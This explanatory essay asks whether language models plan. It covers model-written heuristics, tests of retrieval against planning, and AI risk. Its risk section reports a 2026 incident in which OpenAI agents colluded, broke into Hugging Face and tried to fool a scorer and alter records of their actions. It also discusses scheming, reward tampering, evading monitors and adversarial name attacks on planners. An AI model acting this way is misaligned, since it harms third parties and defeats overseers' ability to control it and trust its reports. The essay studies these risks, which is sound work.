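The table compares R1's heuristics with three others. The FF heuristic ran in the same Python planner as R1's. The other two ran in Fast Downward, which is written in C++, a much faster language. They are the additive heuristic, which was the best of the standard ones in the comparison, and a heuristic learned from training problems by a leading method.

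| Problems solved out of 90 | FF | Additive | Learned | Written by R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| **Total out of 720** | **243** | **324** | **371** | **373** |

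R1's heuristics matched the best learned ones despite running in a slower planner, and they worked on problems much larger than those in training. In Blocksworld, the largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. The heuristics did badly in Floortile, however, and no better than the standard ones in Sokoban. Generating all 200 candidates with R1 cost about $6.

The same approach can work without PDDL. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes problems, including some that are hard to express in PDDL, in an ordinary programming language and again leaves the search to a sound algorithm. This partly answers Kambhampati and colleagues' complaint that handing the search to a planner limits a system to what PDDL can express.

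### Proving that the plans are optimal

R1's heuristics sometimes overestimate the distance to the goal, so they are unsuitable for optimal planning. An admissible heuristic never overestimates. Guided by one, the search algorithm A* returns a cheapest plan if it has enough time and a plan exists. In October 2026, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics together with proofs that they are admissible. The model had to prove two things about each heuristic *h*:

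- *h*(*s*) = 0 in every goal state *s*.
- *h*(*s*) ≤ *c*(*a*) + *h*(*s*′) whenever an action *a*, with cost *c*(*a*), leads from state *s* to state *s*′.

The second condition means no action lowers the estimate by more than the action costs. The estimate must fall to zero by the end of any plan, so it can't start higher than the plan's total cost.

For Miconic, the domain in which a lift carries passengers, GPT-5.6 Sol produced

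*h* = 2*W* + *R* + *F*,

where *W* is the number of passengers waiting, *R* is the number in the lift, and *F* is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, and each passenger in the lift only has to leave. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another from 3 to 2. The estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes seven actions, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice. The estimate is close and errs on the permitted side, but the planner still has to search.

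GPT-5.6 Sol tested its heuristics on training problems and revised them, trying about ten versions per domain. The program Lean checked whether each proof was correct, and a separate program rejected forbidden shortcuts such as unproved assumptions. All 13 domains, including three new, unpublished ones, got an accepted heuristic and proof. Each domain took about 70 minutes and $17 on average.

Pereira and colleagues then compared their planner with Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, allowing five minutes per problem:

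| Problems solved optimally | LeanPlan without guidance | Scorpion | LeanPlan with generated heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains (900 problems) | 154 | 221 | 281 |
| Three new domains (270 problems) | 8 | 51 | 67 |

The Spanner domain accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition problems that LeanPlan solved. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads Scorpion by 209 to 191, though Scorpion solved more problems in four of the ten domains. The result depends somewhat on the choice of domains, but it shows that language models can help with optimal planning, where unaided models remain well behind.

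Each proof covers only problems that meet its stated assumptions, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it searches. The checks revealed an error in a Floortile competition problem, which listed a tile as clear although a robot was standing on it, so another robot could have moved onto the same tile. Human experts had published that file, so language models aren't the only source of faulty PDDL. Pereira and colleagues warn that a plan proved optimal for inaccurate PDDL may still be unsafe or wasteful in practice.

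### Solving a whole domain in advance

In September 2026, Stein and colleagues eliminated the search by using the programs described earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one program for each domain and then tried to prove it correct. The programs used strategies that language models had devised in earlier work. The researchers checked these strategies and revised them where necessary. Ten of the 13 programs solved all six trial problems on the first attempt, and the other three did so after one correction.

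The proofs were harder. GPT-5.6 Sol proved seven programs correct by writing each proof all at once and correcting it when Lean found errors. For the other six domains, it replied that a complete proof was too complex. The researchers then let it sketch the proof and fill in the smaller steps one at a time. This worked for all six except Transport. People also had to list facts that always hold, such as "every nut is either loose or tight".

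### Who is doing the planning?

The answer depends on which part of the system generates and compares the possible courses of action:

| What the model writes | How the system finds a plan | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A PDDL problem or action rules | A classical planner searches | The plan may solve the wrong problem |
| Candidate plans in LLM-Modulo | The model proposes plans and critics accept or reject them | The model may never propose a valid plan |
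| A heuristic | A search program follows its estimates | The search may run out of time |
| A general strategy | The strategy produces the plan without search | The problem may fall outside the set the proof covers |

In translation, the model only assists. It writes the PDDL, as an engineer would, and the planner does all the searching. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes options and the critics evaluate them, so both take part in the search.

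The phrase fits less well when a model writes the heuristic. The model doesn't plan then, because it isn't running when the planner solves a problem. But Hoffmann and Nebel don't plan anything when someone runs FF either, and nobody would say that they only assisted it, because they designed the part that made it a good planner. GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar claim to credit for LeanPlan, which solved 154 competition problems without the model's heuristics and 281 with them. A model can also write the search program itself, which then runs outside the model, as GPT-6 Astra did to find routes in a maze game.

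Sceptics can correctly point out that the guarantees in all these systems come from the external software. Lean could check the proofs just as well if a human expert wrote LeanPlan's heuristics. The guarantee would disappear if another language model replaced Lean as the judge, which is a good reason to keep the checker.

But proving that a heuristic is admissible doesn't make it useful for finding plans. Pereira and colleagues point out that a heuristic that always returns zero is admissible too. Lean would accept the proof, but the heuristic would give A* no information about where the goal was. The language model supplied the useful information about where to search, and Lean only confirmed that the heuristic was admissible. So the sceptics are right about the source of the guarantees, but "only assists" understates what the models contribute.

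A model that uses outside software may also be able to plan without it. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well on the PlanBench problems without a planner as with one. A developer might still prefer to have a model write a heuristic once, for a few cents or dollars, because a planner can reuse it on every later problem and the developer doesn't have to pay for another long answer each time.

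## What evidence would settle the question?

A high score alone can't show whether a model retrieves its plans or works them out, so researchers need problems on which the two methods would produce different results.

### What each hypothesis predicts

A model that retrieves should do well on the kinds of problem that fill its training text, and badly when a problem stops resembling that text. A model that plans should care less about familiarity and more about how much work a problem takes:

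| What researchers vary | If the model retrieves | If the model plans |
|---|---|---|
| How common the type of problem is in training text | Accuracy follows how common it is | Little effect if the problems are equally hard |
| The names | Accuracy drops | Accuracy holds up |
| A single rule | The model gives the old answer | The answer changes to fit the new rule |
| How much search a problem needs | Little effect on familiar types | Accuracy drops as the search grows |
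| How many intermediate tokens the model may write | Little gain | Accuracy rises, especially on hard problems |

Plan length is a poor measure of how much search a problem needs. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls with two grippers. The Gripper plans have up to 29 actions but repeat a simple pattern, whereas the Blocksworld plans have at most 14 actions but involve subgoals that interfere with each other. A better measure is how many states a classical planner examines before it finds a plan.

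Results will rarely show only retrieval or only planning. People mix memory with looking ahead, and a model might retrieve a method in Blocksworld but work out its plans in a domain it has never seen. Researchers should therefore expect both effects and measure the size of each.

### Does accuracy follow familiarity?

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, tested the prediction about familiarity on simple text tasks. The researchers reasoned that training on next-word prediction should make a model better at common tasks and at producing likely text. For example, they found that models reversed a list of words more accurately when the reversed list was a likely sequence.

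McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, yet o1-preview's accuracy was 92% when the hidden messages were the most likely kind of text and 47% when they were the least likely.

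Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of a task, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview scored almost the same on both versions, 100% on the common one and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview was more accurate at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

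The model o1-preview could follow unfamiliar procedures, but familiarity still helped it. These tasks involve no planning, and o1-preview is an old model, but the same method would work for planning problems. Researchers could compare common and rare domains that are equally hard for a classical planner, counting both correct plans and tokens used.

Outsiders can't see what developers trained their models on. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) got around this by training their own models on 50,000 written descriptions of grids no larger than 10 by 10, each with exactly one route to the goal. They then tested the models on grids of up to 20 by 20. Models that learned to write only the route, or to trace it back from the goal before writing it, generally failed on the larger grids.

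Other versions learned to list the possible moves from each position until they reached the goal, and then to trace the route back. They found more than 40% of the routes at a complexity of 25 on the researchers' scale, even though the training grids went no higher than 15. This method meets the process criterion for search, and it carried over to harder problems, while learned answers did not. The result shows what a model can do after training on written-out searches, but it doesn't show what commercial models do.

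### Changing one rule

One test is to change a rule so that the remembered answer is no longer correct. In the three-block problem, for example, C sits on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The changed version adds a rule that C may not rest on the table.

Under the new rule that C can't be put on the table, no plan exists, because the goal is a tower with C at the bottom. The rest of the prompt still describes one of the best-known problems in planning, so a model that answers from memory will give the usual six steps. A validator with the new rule would reject that plan at step 2, which puts C on the table.

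Now add a fourth block, D, which stands on the table with nothing on it. A plan exists again:

1. unstack C from A
2. stack C on D
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

Only step 2 differs from the usual plan. A model's answers to the two problems are more informative together than separately:

| Answer without D | Answer with D | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The usual six steps | The usual six steps | The model ignored the new rule, as it would if it retrieved the plan |
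| No plan exists | C goes on D | The model applied the rule and adapted the plan |
| No plan exists | No plan exists | The model may treat any odd rule as a trick question |
| The usual six steps | C goes on D | The model can use the rule but fails to recognise, or to report, that a problem has no solution |

The test also needs a version with D but without the rule. In that version C can go on the table or on D, and both choices lead to a six-step plan. If a model puts C on D in 20 of 100 attempts without the rule and 95 of 100 with it, the rule changed its behaviour. If it usually puts C on D even without the rule, its correct answer is little evidence that it took the rule into account.

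Even the best pair of answers doesn't prove that the model looked far ahead, because it can detect that the goal breaks the rule without considering any actions. A harder rule would allow at most two blocks on the table at once. The start has two blocks on the table and the goal has one, so both are allowed. But when the hand lifts C, A and B are already on the table, so C can only go on one of them. While C is there, the hand can't put A directly on B or B directly on A to make room, so C never reaches the table. No plan exists, and the model has to work through the moves to find this out. If the limit is three, the usual six steps work again.

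A model that fails might be relying on memory, or it might be unable to handle the rule. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) controlled for this by taking 97 well-known puzzles and making each one trivial with a small edit. In one puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

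The models, which included o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did well on the famous puzzles and badly on the trivial ones. The researchers then retold some of the trivial puzzles with new details, such as football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the retold versions, so at least some of the failures came from remembering the original puzzles. The same control would work for the three-block problem, for example by replacing the blocks with crates on a dock.

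In *LLM+AL* (2025), four older models solved a standard river-crossing puzzle but failed on a variant with a shorter solution, while OpenAI's o1 solved both. Huang, Mohan and colleagues have come closest to running the changed-rule test on a larger scale, in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025). They wrote 100 one-sentence constraints for Blocksworld and another 100 for a game about finding a coin in a house. Some constraints, such as one that limits every stack to a single block, left no valid plan. Adding a constraint consistently halved the performance of four reasoning models.

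The retrieval hypothesis predicts that result, but there are two other possible explanations. First, a constraint can make a problem harder. One constraint requires the hand to move a yellow block straight after a red one, which lengthens the example plan from four actions to six. Second, the models must have had some trouble expressing the new rule correctly, because performance also fell when they only translated the problem into a formal language and other software searched for the plan.

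### What can the other tests exclude?

Most of these tests tell us more when a model passes than when it fails:

| Test | What a success would count against | What else could cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented domain | The model needs to have seen the domain | Misunderstanding the rules |
| Random names, with a check for recognition | The model relies on familiar words or on recognising the domain | Losing track of meaningless strings |
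| Unsolvable problems mixed with solvable ones | The model writes a plausible plan for any problem | A habit of always giving a plan |
| Shortest plans | The model follows a simple recipe | Good planning that stops at the first valid plan |
| Replanning after a surprise | The model recites a finished plan | Overlooking the new information |
| Editing the internal state | The represented situation has no effect on the plan | Editing the wrong part of the network |

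Failures with changed names are especially hard to interpret. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to choose names that would make other models fail. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89% of their Blocksworld problems when the names were ordinary, 56% when they were random English words and 33% when the trained model chose them. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that models are fragile when they have to rely on planning ability alone.

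Another of their results points to a different explanation. In a task about fetching a key and unlocking a door, the hostile names cut R1's success rate from 83% to 14%. When R1 instead wrote code that handed the problem to a solver, the names cut the rate from 98% to 3%. The solver did the searching, so the names must have interfered with how R1 described the problem. In a task about walking to an object, when the researchers asked R1 to work out what the hostile names meant, it got most of them right and planned well with its own translations. These failures are therefore weak evidence that R1 can't plan.

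A success is easier to interpret than a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its score with random names, even in domains it hadn't visibly recognised, so familiar words could not have been the main source of its plans.

Invented domains avoid meaningless names. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote two, one about assigning traffic to computer servers and one about placing patients in hospital beds. Their models did not do consistently worse on these than on three standard domains, which is slight evidence against the idea that the models depended on familiar domains. But the researchers didn't match the domains for difficulty. The server plans need at most eight actions, while the longest plan in Logistics needs 63. An invented domain can also resemble an old one, since moving patients between wards is much like moving packages between cities.

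To test models on unsolvable problems, researchers have to be certain that no plan exists. They also need solvable problems that look similar, because otherwise a model could do well by calling every problem impossible. The models in the same study instead missed most of the unsolvable tasks, and they wrongly called a solvable one impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. When they planned without interaction, more than half of the unsolvable cases they recognised came from a single task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball.

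Asking for a shortest plan exposes wasteful recipes, such as putting every block on the table before building. The three-block problem is too easy for this test, but Blocksworld problems with many of the overlapping deadlocks that Gupta and Nau describe would suit it. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes how to score such a test. Once VAL has accepted a plan, Fast Downward finds the shortest possible length for comparison.

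To test replanning, someone could place A on C after the model has put C on the table in the original three-block problem. The model could still pick up B, the next step it remembers, but it could not then stack B on C, because C is no longer clear. It would first have to put A back on the table, and it can only do this if it checks the current state. In tasks without surprises, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' online systems checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions.

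The most direct evidence about how a model plans comes from editing its internal state. In the version where C may not rest on the table, suppose two blocks, D and E, are free and a model is about to put C on D. Researchers could then edit its activations to represent D as covered. If the model now chooses E, its choice depended on whether D was free. To show that it compared the two options, researchers would also have to change the outcome it predicts for each and check whether its choice changes accordingly.

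### What makes a test trustworthy?

Planning researchers have spent decades learning how to run fair tests. Five of them drew up guidelines for work on language models in May 2025, and presented them at the ICML conference in 2026. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, complain that recent studies repeat mistakes their field had already corrected. Their checklist has six points:

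1. Define the planning problem and its assumptions.
2. State what the method guarantees and, where possible, how hard the problem is.
3. Compare the method with strong ones that offer the same guarantees.
4. Check every plan with an independent, sound validator.
5. Report the full budget: time, memory, calls to the model, retries and tools.
6. Test many domains, with problems that grow in size and that the model hasn't seen.

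New problems are easy to produce, since planning researchers have written random generators for more than 60 domains. But Katz and colleagues warn that a new problem may be an old one with different labels. Larger problems aren't always harder. In a test with 7 to 20 blocks, for example, the hand can move at most five of them if no plan exceeds ten steps.

The validator should also be separate from the system it checks. Katz and colleagues say that some studies checked plans with code written for a single task, which may not detect when a plan uses a forbidden action. They also reject using language models to judge plans. La Malfa and colleagues, who used one this way, call the practice difficult and potentially ill-posed.

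The number of tries a model gets matters because a poor planner can look good by guessing until a validator accepts a plan. Katz and colleagues point out that this works only when valid plans are common among the model's guesses, and that the number of tries needed can become very large when they are rare.

How often a model finds a shortest plan is useful evidence about whether it is following a recipe that produces longer plans than necessary. The guidelines call this count meaningless for any method that can't guarantee a shortest plan. That makes sense in a contest between optimal planners, but it seems too strict for this question.

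In an October 2026 paper, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues turned each planning claim made for AI agents into something a program can check. Tree of Thoughts, for example, is supposed to look ahead, so it should solve more problems and waste fewer actions. In their tests, it used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly and solved fewer problems with three of the four models. They recommend that researchers report illegal actions, types of failure and resource use as well as success, say whether a system plans before or while acting, and include unsolvable tasks.

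Their study also shows that a convincing test needs many problems. With 40 solvable tasks and many comparisons, two prompting methods had to differ by at least 25 percentage points before the researchers could rule out chance. The best prompting method raised one model's score by 20 points, which wasn't enough. The researchers also deliberately left out reasoning models.

Even if researchers follow these recommendations, either side could still reinterpret a result afterwards. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a guide for social scientists who use language models, advises researchers to define success before a study begins and to register that definition publicly. Sceptics and optimists could do this together. For example, they could agree on 200 pairs of changed-rule problems, each pair containing one problem that has a solution and one that doesn't, and write down which scores would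 count for and against retrieval. A model would get credit only for solving the first problem and recognising that the second has no solution, so one that always gives a plan, or always says that none exists, would score zero.

### Disagreements about the word

Suppose everyone agrees, after all these tests, that a model solves most new problems, adapts to changed rules and compares alternatives in its intermediate tokens, but occasionally returns an invalid plan. Kambhampati could still say that the model doesn't plan, because its plans aren't guaranteed to be valid, and Corrêa and colleagues could still say that it does. They would expect the same results from any further experiment, so no experiment could settle their disagreement.

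One simple test is to ask both sides to predict what a model will do, without using the word "plan". If their predictions match, they disagree only about what the word means.

Experiments can't settle several of the disputes in this debate, including whether planning requires a guarantee, whether following a reliable recipe is planning, and whether a model's intermediate tokens count as part of the model. Nor can they settle whether models only retrieve, unless sceptics say which problems a model should fail on if that claim is true. Experiments can, however, test LeCun's claim that text alone can't teach a model what actions do.

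Some disputes are about which tasks count as planning problems. Katz and colleagues consider the objection that strict tests of validity are unfair for the open-ended requests language models deal with. They reply that such tasks fall outside standard planning until someone defines them precisely. No experiment can show whether "organise a nice weekend" is a planning problem. If the user adds a budget, a train timetable and a list of places to visit, a program can check whether the model's plan would work.

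The choice of definition still matters in practice. A hospital manager who reads that a model "can plan" may assume nobody needs to check its bed assignments, while one who reads that it "can't plan" may not try a model that would have found a workable assignment most of the time.

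## Why does the answer matter for the risks of AI?

Some researchers worry that a future AI system could take power away from people and keep it. A system that did this as a means to some other goal would have to foresee what the power would let it do, so this risk depends on its ability to plan. Other risks, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, don't depend on planning.

### Planning as a route to power

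Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the worry down into six premises:

1. By 2070, developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science or hacking, that plan, and that understand what power over people would bring.
2. Developers will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive to use.
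4. Some of these systems will seek power in unintended ways once people use them, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will go so far that nearly everyone permanently loses power.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Premise 1 includes what Carlsmith calls agentic planning, which means making plans and carrying them out to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. The argument relies on planning most in premise 4. More computing power, or freedom from interference, would help with almost any objective, so a planner with a bad objective has a reason to acquire them and to stop people switching it off. A system that can't connect gaining power now with achieving something later has no such reason. Carlsmith contrasts the danger from a power-seeking planner with nuclear contamination, which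 is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole is

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5).

In 2021, Carlsmith gave premise 1 a probability of about 65% and the whole argument a probability of about 5%. He later raised the second figure to more than 10%. On the 2021 figures, the other five premises have a combined probability of about 8%. Proof that AI systems will be able to plan in this way would therefore raise the 2021 estimate for the whole argument from about 5% to at most about 8%, while proof that they never will would reduce it to zero.

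The sceptics' case against language models isn't a proof of that kind, because premise 1 covers AI systems of every design. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero and some self-driving cars as planners, but they don't worry him because they lack the broader understanding that premise 1 also requires. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, has no model of anything beyond the board. If language models can't plan, developers could still use another design or connect a language model to planning software.

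He also thinks a weaker version of the argument might hold without planning, if training produced power-seeking in some other way. For example, a model rewarded for obtaining extra access might keep obtaining it out of habit.

Carlsmith counts a system as planning if people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it chooses actions for their expected results, whatever algorithm it uses. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't count unless it does so to promote an objective of its own or one that somebody has given it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on competition problems therefore shows that it has a skill a dangerous planner would need, but not that it uses this skill to pursue anything beyond the answer.

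### Deceiving the people in charge

Planning also plays a part in theories of deceptive AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a "schemer" if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer would have to understand that it was in training, have a goal that extended beyond the current training episode, and work backwards from that goal to conclude that behaving well now would help. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25% that standard training would produce a schemer, assuming the system was goal-directed, understood its situation, and was somewhat more capable than humans.

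A dangerous plan could be very short. A model could behave well now and act differently once nobody can step in. A model that fails to complete a plan of 1,000 steps might still manage this one. The hard part is predicting how people will respond and telling a real opportunity from a trap, and Blocksworld scores don't measure either ability.

Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that scheming takes extra reasoning. That reasoning might lower a system's performance, so training might select against scheming. Developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or by making them reason in notes that people can read.

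A model can also mislead people without planning to. If careless graders reward answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident even when it's wrong. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which AI companies can sign, defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". An official who applies this definition doesn't have to decide whether the model planned anything.

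The difference between habit and prediction would show up in new situations, as it does with planning problems. A habit of misleading people should work mainly in situations like those in training, while a system that predicted its overseers' responses could adapt to a safety test that nobody had used before.

### A law about planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues call on governments to stop developers from building "long-term planning agents" above a certain level of capability, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon.

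This definition is close to the process criterion, since the algorithm has to compare plans by their expected results. A recipe wouldn't count, however many steps it had. Cohen agrees that the definition doesn't imply harm, and says that some long-term planning agents would in theory be wonderful. He wants to restrict them because he thinks nobody can safely test the most capable ones. Testers who give such an agent a real chance to escape may lose control of it. If they fake the chance, the agent may detect the test and behave well until it is in use.

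It is unclear whether language models fall under the definition. Just before OpenAI released o1, Cohen said they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, because he expects them to be roughly as competent as the people they imitate. Reasoning models fit this exemption poorly because their training rewards answers that pass a check, whether or not a person would have written them.

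A company could also exploit the word "designed" by saying that it designed its model to answer questions, and it could quote Kambhampati to argue that the model doesn't plan anyway. In practice, Cohen would rely on a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computing power that a dangerous agent would need. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out on its own. With either approach, a regulator could act before researchers settle the dispute about mechanism. Some harmless systems would also face restrictions, which Cohen accepts.

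### Would explicit objectives make planners safer?

LeCun thinks explicit planning would make AI safer. In the design he favours, engineers could write safety objectives into the function that the system minimises when it chooses a plan. A kitchen robot could have a very large penalty for swinging a knife near a person, so it would reject any plan it predicted would lead to that. A language model has no such component, only the tendencies it acquired in training.

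This is an advantage if the objective and the predictions are right, but the objective may be wrong. *LeWorldModel*'s planner, for example, judges a plan by how closely the predicted camera image matches an image of the goal. If a much more capable robot used the same objective, it could score as well by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera as by tidying the room. A poor planner might never find that shortcut, so an error in the objective becomes more dangerous as the planner improves.

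Cohen's research develops this objection into a formal argument. As he explained on the podcast, it concerns agents that meet four assumptions:

- They form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- They act rationally under uncertainty, and gather information when it is worth the cost.
- They don't rule out in advance that interfering with the signals that tell them how well they are doing could count as success.
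- Experimenting with those signals isn't extremely costly for them.

Cohen concludes that if such an agent could also take over the infrastructure around it, it probably would, in order to set its own score to the maximum and stop anyone from changing it back. According to LawZero's profile *Michael Cohen*, this work covers advanced algorithms that plan explicitly for the long term with a learned world model. LeCun recommends these features, although today's small systems are far from meeting the first assumption.

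LeCun could reply that engineers can inspect an explicit objective and correct it. They could also limit how far ahead the system plans. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it would have nothing to gain from power outside the room. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for much commercial work, but the proposal shows that the risk depends on how far ahead a planner looks as well as how well it plans.

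Safety objectives also depend on the world model's predictions, which can apparently fail after a change as small as a new background colour. Even if a robot's objective penalizes swinging a knife near people, the robot can't avoid doing so if it fails to predict where the knife will go.

### Agents that act without planning

If the sceptics are right, language models are unlikely to carry out a strategy against the people who run them. But companies already let models take actions, and Kambhampati and colleagues warned in 2024 that acting without the ability to plan is "a recipe for unpleasant consequences". They mention travel guides generated by language models, which disappointed buyers who mistook them for usable plans.

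An agent can do more harm than a bad guidebook. For example, an agent asked to move a company's records to a new server and clear the old one might clear the old server before copying the records. Both actions are sensible, but they are in the wrong order. The three-block problem has the same kind of interaction between actions, but there the hand can put a block back.

Carlsmith thinks people can contain this sort of damage more easily, because a system that isn't seeking power won't resist being stopped. People may still stop it too late to save the records, and other copies of the model may be making the same mistake elsewhere. An external checker would help if someone has written the rule that a backup must exist before anything is deleted.

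### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

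Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for another way to get a passing score. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments covering several approaches. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved the group's results alone. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied.

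This is strong evidence of sustained action towards a goal. The agents also tried to anticipate a check on their behaviour, as theories of deception assume a schemer would. They assumed the scorer would examine how they had solved each task and planned around that, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering records was about fooling this automated scorer, never people.

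The incident doesn't show how any single agent chose its actions. So many agents working for days can make a lot of progress by trying many things and sharing what works, even if each looks only a step or two ahead. The group meets the process criterion more clearly than its members do, because it pursued several approaches at once and hundreds of agents switched when one approach made progress.

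The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated network attack with 32 steps. A model that completes it has kept to one goal through a long series of actions. But a model could do this without working out the whole route in advance, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time:

| Attempts allowed at each step | Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
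|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 0.08% |
| Two | 96% | 27% |
| Three | 99.2% | 77% |

This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. If so, persistence and clear feedback can make up for much of a model's lack of foresight. The model may also have learned the general order of the steps from security texts in its training data.

METR's time horizons have similar limits as evidence. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Completing such tasks takes sustained work, but hours of human effort don't measure how much search a task needs. A person might spend most of a day reading manuals that the model already knows.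 The model also fails half the time on tasks of this length, which is far too often for people to leave it unsupervised.

### Where could people see the plan?

If models plan mainly in their intermediate tokens, people may be able to read a harmful plan before the model carries it out. The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, in which the agents often stated their aims explicitly. Agents even acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in altering their written reasoning.

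METR isn't sure why, but it suggests that the agents may never have learned to write this text as if a scorer might read it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on what the text contains. If so, the text may reveal less when a developer rewards or punishes models for what they write there.

METR couldn't work out what some passages in the models' reasoning traces meant. There was also far too much text for people to read, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It is still disputed whether the traces reflect how a model reaches its decisions. The EU code lists reasoning traces among the ways to make a model evaluation more trustworthy, but only if they represent the model's inner workings and evaluators can read them.

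Plans inside the network are much harder to see than plans written out in text. Researchers have found a rhyme in a language model's activations a few words before the model wrote it, but nobody has shown that they can read a long plan of action from the activations of a leading model. Someone who monitors only the written text could miss such a plan.

Software written by a model falls somewhere between the two. Anyone can read a program that searches for a route, but the route doesn't exist until the program runs, and the model may never write it out in its own text. Overseers would have to record what the program does as well as what the model writes.

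### Which kind of planning matters for risk?

Each of the four criteria for planning helps with a different part of the problem:

| Criterion | What it helps to judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: valid plans for new problems | How much a system could achieve, for good or ill | How it will behave when its incentives change |
| Process: comparing alternatives | Whether it could find a new way around a safeguard | What goal it is pursuing |
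| Representation: a readable, alterable plan | Whether overseers could detect or change a plan in time | Plans held in text or in other software |
| Guarantee: every plan is valid | Whether its plans will work as intended | Whether the intention is harmless |

A guarantee that a plan will work protects people from blunders, but it would also make a plan with a bad goal more dangerous. Even without a guarantee, a system that fails at nine attempts out of ten could do great harm if failing had no consequences for it.

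Succeeding at a harmful task is enough to show that a system is dangerous. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether the agents compared alternatives or recombined what they had read. Good behaviour on a safety test is harder to interpret, because a scheming model would also pass if it recognised the test. To conclude that a model is safe, the testers would need to know why it behaved well.

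Success also reveals little about a system's goal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The two explanations call for different precautions, because hiding the solutions more carefully would remove the first motive but do little about the second.
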